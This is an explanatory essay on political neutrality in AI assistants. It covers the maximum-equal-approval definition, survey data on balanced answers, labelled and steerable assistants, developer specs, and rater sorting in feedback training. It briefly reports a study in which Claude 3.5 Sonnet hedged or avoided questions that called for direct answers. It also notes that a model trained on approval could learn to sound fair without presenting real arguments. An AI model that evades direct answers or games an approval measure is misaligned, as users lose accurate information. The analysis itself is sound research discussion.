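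A sixth possible standard is that an assistant should never change anyone's political views. Stray (2025) rejects this in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* because a model trained to leave opinions unchanged would have to hide or dispute good evidence. In an early-2024 experiment that Stray describes, conversations with several models increased people's stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Stray argues that this shift would show bias if the models had left out important information, but not if they had only offered better arguments.

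None of these standards reliably produces accurate answers, so a developer also needs a target for accuracy and a way to decide whether neutrality or accuracy applies. *AI's Political Architecture* suggests that companies disclose when a model defaults to neutrality and when it states a factual conclusion.

Models do not always make this distinction well. Fisher and colleagues gave four models 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers thought called for a direct answer. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Companies have since replaced these models, and people could reasonably dispute that all those rights are settled. But the result suggests that a model trained to be balanced may also give balanced answers where its developer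 would prefer direct ones.

### How maximum equal approval works

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned Stray's proposal into a formal definition. For a question x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that the two sides give the answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

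y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x).

If a neutral answer didn't have to be on the frontier, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. If approval changes smoothly as the wording changes, and each side has some answers that it likes better than the other side does, both sides approve equally of exactly one point on the frontier. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and pick the one that comes closest.

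To see what this means for accuracy, suppose a developer has three possible answers to the question about the 2020 election. The approval figures are invented.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain "no" | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| "Nobody can be sure" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "No", with an account of how courts and recounts checked the main claims | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

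If the developer considers only the plain "no" and the hedge, both are on the frontier and the method selects the hedge, although it is misleading. Adding the explained "no" removes the hedge from the frontier, because both sides prefer it to the hedge. The method then selects the explained "no" because its gap is smaller than that of the plain "no". The method therefore selects a true answer only if someone can write one that both sides prefer to an evasive answer.

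Stray and colleagues expect that to happen often, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side. But they leave the question to future research, and their study excluded purely factual disputes. A developer who trains a model on approval also runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A model could learn to sound fair without presenting each side's best arguments.

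Critics also object that treating two sides equally preserves the status quo if one of them has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. They add that favoring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. These replies are reasonable for an assistant meant to keep both sides as users, though they do not show that the two sides' arguments are equally good.

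Defining neutrality also requires deciding who counts as a side. For countries with more than two main positions on an issue, Stray and colleagues suggest grouping people by opinion. If an answer covers five positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a fifth of the population would be guaranteed representation. Representation would then depend on how many people hold a view, not on whether it is true, so an answer could include a popular falsehood or leave out a truth that few people accept.

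### What 7,434 people approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they adapted ten questions, mostly from Reddit posts, that ranged from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging tradeoffs. Each of the 7,434 American participants rated answers on four issues without knowing which model had written them. The researchers converted these five-point ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

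| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 points on average. Readers on both sides rated these answers 0.06 (about 8%) lower than answers that took their own side. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Grok's default answers show why equal approval alone isn't enough. The two sides rated them almost equally, but the answers reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues, because other answers usually pleased both sides more.

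These figures allow a rough estimate of how a balanced assistant would change the motive to switch. A conservative who gets GPT's default answers would gain 0.14 in approval by moving to an assistant that takes the conservative side. If GPT gave balanced answers by default, that gain would fall by more than half, to 0.06. For a liberal, balanced answers would raise the gain from moving to a liberal assistant slightly, from 0.03 to 0.06. Since most conversations aren't about politics, a gain of 0.06 seems a weak reason for either of them to give up a familiar product.

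On some issues, the motive is much stronger than the averages suggest. The balanced answers lost 26% of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14% of liberals' on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones. The few who rated balanced answers that low are probably the users most likely to look for another assistant.

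People can also consider an answer fair even if they like it less. When survey respondents rated whether an answer was fair, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower than one-sided ones. Stray originally proposed asking whether an answer fairly included the reader's perspective, which is probably an easier test to pass than approval. Approval is probably the better predictor of whether people will switch assistants, because it correlated with trust in the model and willingness to use it again.

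The study shows that Americans who disagree can like the same answer, but not that they would stay with the same assistant, because participants never had to choose one. They rated single answers with the model's name hidden, which removed any effect of Musk's reputation or of politicians' warnings about ChatGPT. Real users also ask follow-up questions and may dislike a product that gives the other side's case every time. GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, and other models might write them better or worse.

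### A neutral default for everyone

Some researchers want the most widely used assistants to give everyone a balanced answer by default. Stray and colleagues argue that one source trusted by both sides is better than several sources trusted by hostile groups. They think society needs some assistants that are widely used and broadly trusted, though not every assistant has to be neutral. Their results support the argument, since balanced answers lose relatively little approval. Developers can also train for balance directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used human-feedback methods to teach a single small model to present several perspectives.

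A neutral default should not simply copy public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues define a distributionally pluralistic model as one that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population thinks abortion should be legal, the model would tell about 60% of users that it should be legal and 40% that it shouldn't, so each user would hear only one view. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey but not for advising a person. It also requires choosing a population, and *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether that should be the world's users, a local community, experts or marginalized groups.

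The main objection to a neutral default is that it gives a few companies the power to decide which views are reasonable and which facts are settled. A single assistant would also expose both parties to the same mistakes. Fisher and colleagues warn that balanced answers can be long and give weak positions more credit than they deserve.

Companies can reduce these problems by publishing their criteria and letting outsiders from both parties test the answers. They can also say how strong the evidence for each view is. On the minimum wage, an assistant could report that economists disagree without implying that every estimate is equally plausible. These steps don't remove the companies' power, but they make abuses easier to notice.

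### Openly labeled assistants with different politics

Companies could instead give up on neutral assistants and sell conservative, liberal and other kinds under honest labels. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity. Each assistant may lean one way, but users can compare several or pick the one that suits them. The idea comes from the "marketplace of ideas", in which good arguments are supposed to win through competition.

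The best argument for labels is that they don't require anyone to find a neutral point. Someone who knows an assistant is conservative can allow for its lean, whereas a hidden lean in a supposedly neutral product is harder to correct for. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe an assistant's economic and social leanings separately and list likely sources of bias. Labels could differ by country, since an answer that seems moderate in one may seem radical in another.

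But diversity alone doesn't make the information better. Fisher and colleagues' formal condition is that the variance of the assistants' answers exceeds some threshold. A false claim that the 2020 election was stolen increases the variance as effectively as a neglected argument about abortion. Users also have to consult more than one assistant to benefit from the diversity, and many would probably pick the one that agrees with them. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a model can influence people's political decisions even when they know it is biased.

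Users also couldn't reliably predict an assistant's answers from a single party label. In the data from Stray and colleagues, opinions about labor unions and the death penalty were nearly independent of the main liberal-conservative division. An assistant that always took the standard conservative position would disagree with many conservatives on some issues.

Brookings opposes building more conservative alternatives because it expects them to polarize Americans further, though it did not test this prediction. Politically labeled assistants would be less harmful if they had to meet the same factual standards as other assistants. They could then argue differently about abortion while giving the same answer about the 2020 election. No such requirement exists, and labeling an assistant would not enforce one.

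### One assistant that users can steer

Users could also keep the same assistant and choose the perspective it answers from. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully answer a question from a chosen perspective. A user might ask for a Catholic view of abortion, then a libertarian one. With steering, unlike accommodation, the user openly chooses the perspective.

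Factual limits would keep the perspectives users choose from contradicting each other about the evidence. On abortion, the perspective setting could change the moral argument. On the minimum wage, it could change how much weight the answer gives to higher pay and to lost jobs, but not the estimates of either. On the 2020 election, it would not change the answer about who won. This would satisfy many users who might otherwise switch, without requiring a separate assistant for each party.

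Steering has its own risks. Sorensen and colleagues note that someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and that broad ones can produce stereotypes. A "conservative" setting, for example, may caricature what conservatives think. A user who leaves the setting on permanently may hear so little from the other side that a single steerable assistant has the same effect as two partisan ones. Fisher and colleagues raise this concern about what they call reflective neutrality, in which each person gets a model that matches their own bias. Correct facts don't fully solve the problem, because an answer written from one perspective can be accurate and still leave out facts that matter.

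A balanced default with visible steering seems most promising. People who never touch the settings would get both sides, and those who want advocacy could ask for it without switching to another assistant. The assistant could limit the harm from selective facts by showing when an answer takes a requested perspective and offering the balanced answer beside it. No study has tested whether this would keep committed partisans from switching, so the case for it rests on combining results from separate experiments.

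### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, comes close to this combination. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists an earlier version's user-level rules, which included taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Users can explicitly override these rules, so someone can ask for a one-sided case against abortion. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version also treated refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda, which rules out abstention as a general policy.

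On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and says that users can still override user-level principles. In the new version, OpenAI warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. This counts against an assistant that silently gives conservative answers to a user it guesses is conservative.

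The revision also added guidance on memory and context, which bears on accommodation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the guidance explains how models should use memories and past conversations to understand what users want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers but not overgeneralize from it. Changing an answer about gun control because of what the user once said about abortion would seem to break that rule. But a model can also learn from memory that the user likes short answers or a conservative perspective, and developers will have to decide when a remembered preference amounts to a request. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

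Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, published in its current form in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. On political questions, the two approaches differ in how much the developer leaves to the model's judgment. Outsiders can check each answer against a rule such as "be objective unless the user asks otherwise." A model trained to be fair-minded may handle unforeseen questions better, such as a new dispute that mixes facts and values, but critics will find it harder to tell whether a particular answer violated the standard.

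Neither approach settles what counts as objective or fair. A model that follows the Spec and one with an admirable character both still have to decide whether the evidence on the minimum wage is mixed. Both documents also depend on training to take effect, and that training often involves people judging answers.

### How sorting could change the target

If users sort by party, those judgments may change. Sorensen and colleagues point out that standard training on human feedback fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. That average depends on who the raters are. A company that trains on its own users' feedback could therefore end up with a different target after one party's users leave, even if it never decides to change its policy.

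In an invented example, a balanced answer gets 0.70 approval from both sides, while a slanted one gets 0.78 from the side it favors and 0.45 from the other. If a share q of raters belongs to the favored side, the slanted answer's average approval is 0.78q + 0.45(1 − q), which exceeds 0.70 once q is above 0.25/0.33, or about 76%.

| Share of raters on the slanted answer's side | Average approval of the slanted answer | Average approval of the balanced answer |
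|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 65% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The example is realistic in this respect, because the average scores that Stray and colleagues measured would put the tipping point at about 78% for both liberal and conservative slant.

The tipping point would be lower on the most divisive issues. If the slanted answer's own side preferred it to the balanced one by 0.20 instead of 0.08, a rater pool with 56% from that side would be enough for it to win. The tipping point also depends on how feedback is collected. If raters compare two answers and always pick the one they prefer, even slightly, the training data doesn't record that the minority's dislike is much stronger than the majority's preference. The slanted answer then wins whenever its side makes up more than half the raters. Real choices are less consistent, so the tipping point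 would fall somewhere between 50% and 76%.

The raters can also be more one-sided than the users. If 65% of an assistant's users are liberal and liberals are twice as likely as conservatives to rate answers, 79% of the ratings will come from liberals. Training on average approval would then favor liberal answers, more conservatives would leave, and the next round of ratings would be even more one-sided. The reverse could happen with an assistant popular with conservatives. The 2026 study *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* is named for this danger.

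There is no direct evidence that this has happened to a major assistant. Republicans and Democrats mostly use the same large brands, and companies also learn from hired raters, other AI models and written rules. Grok is the most likely candidate, because the people who ask it to check posts on X are disproportionately Republican, but it is unclear how much xAI uses their reactions in training.

The simplest remedy is to give the two sides equal weight, however many raters each has. The slanted answer in the example would then score 0.62 and lose to the balanced one, whatever the mix of users. But equal weighting doesn't guarantee balance. A slanted answer that scored 0.95 with one side and 0.50 with the other would average 0.73 and win. A developer can prevent this by ranking each answer on the lower of its two scores, which is one version of maximum equal approval that Stray and colleagues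 consider. The balanced answer would then win by 0.70 to 0.50.

Equal weighting also fails if the remaining minority is unrepresentative. Conservatives who still use a liberal assistant may be the ones who mind its answers least. If they rated the slanted answer 0.65, instead of the 0.45 that conservatives in general would give it, its average would be 0.72 with equal weights, higher than the balanced answer's. A company would therefore have to recruit raters from outside its user base. Brookings recommends a more politically and geographically diverse group of raters for similar reasons.

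To weight the sides, the company also has to know where each rater stands on each issue, which is sensitive information. Paid volunteers can supply it, as participants did for Stray and colleagues, so the company doesn't have to infer its customers' politics. The company could also report each side's approval separately and accept a new model only if neither side's score falls. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks that keep several objectives separate like this. The company would still need to test accuracy independently, because a false claim about the 2020 election is false however approval is weighted.

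As users sort, these remedies reduce a company's user approval more. For a company with equal numbers of users from both sides, the balanced answer in the example has the higher average approval. A company that draws 90% of its users from one side would lower its average approval from 0.75 to 0.70 by choosing that answer, mainly for the sake of people who have left.
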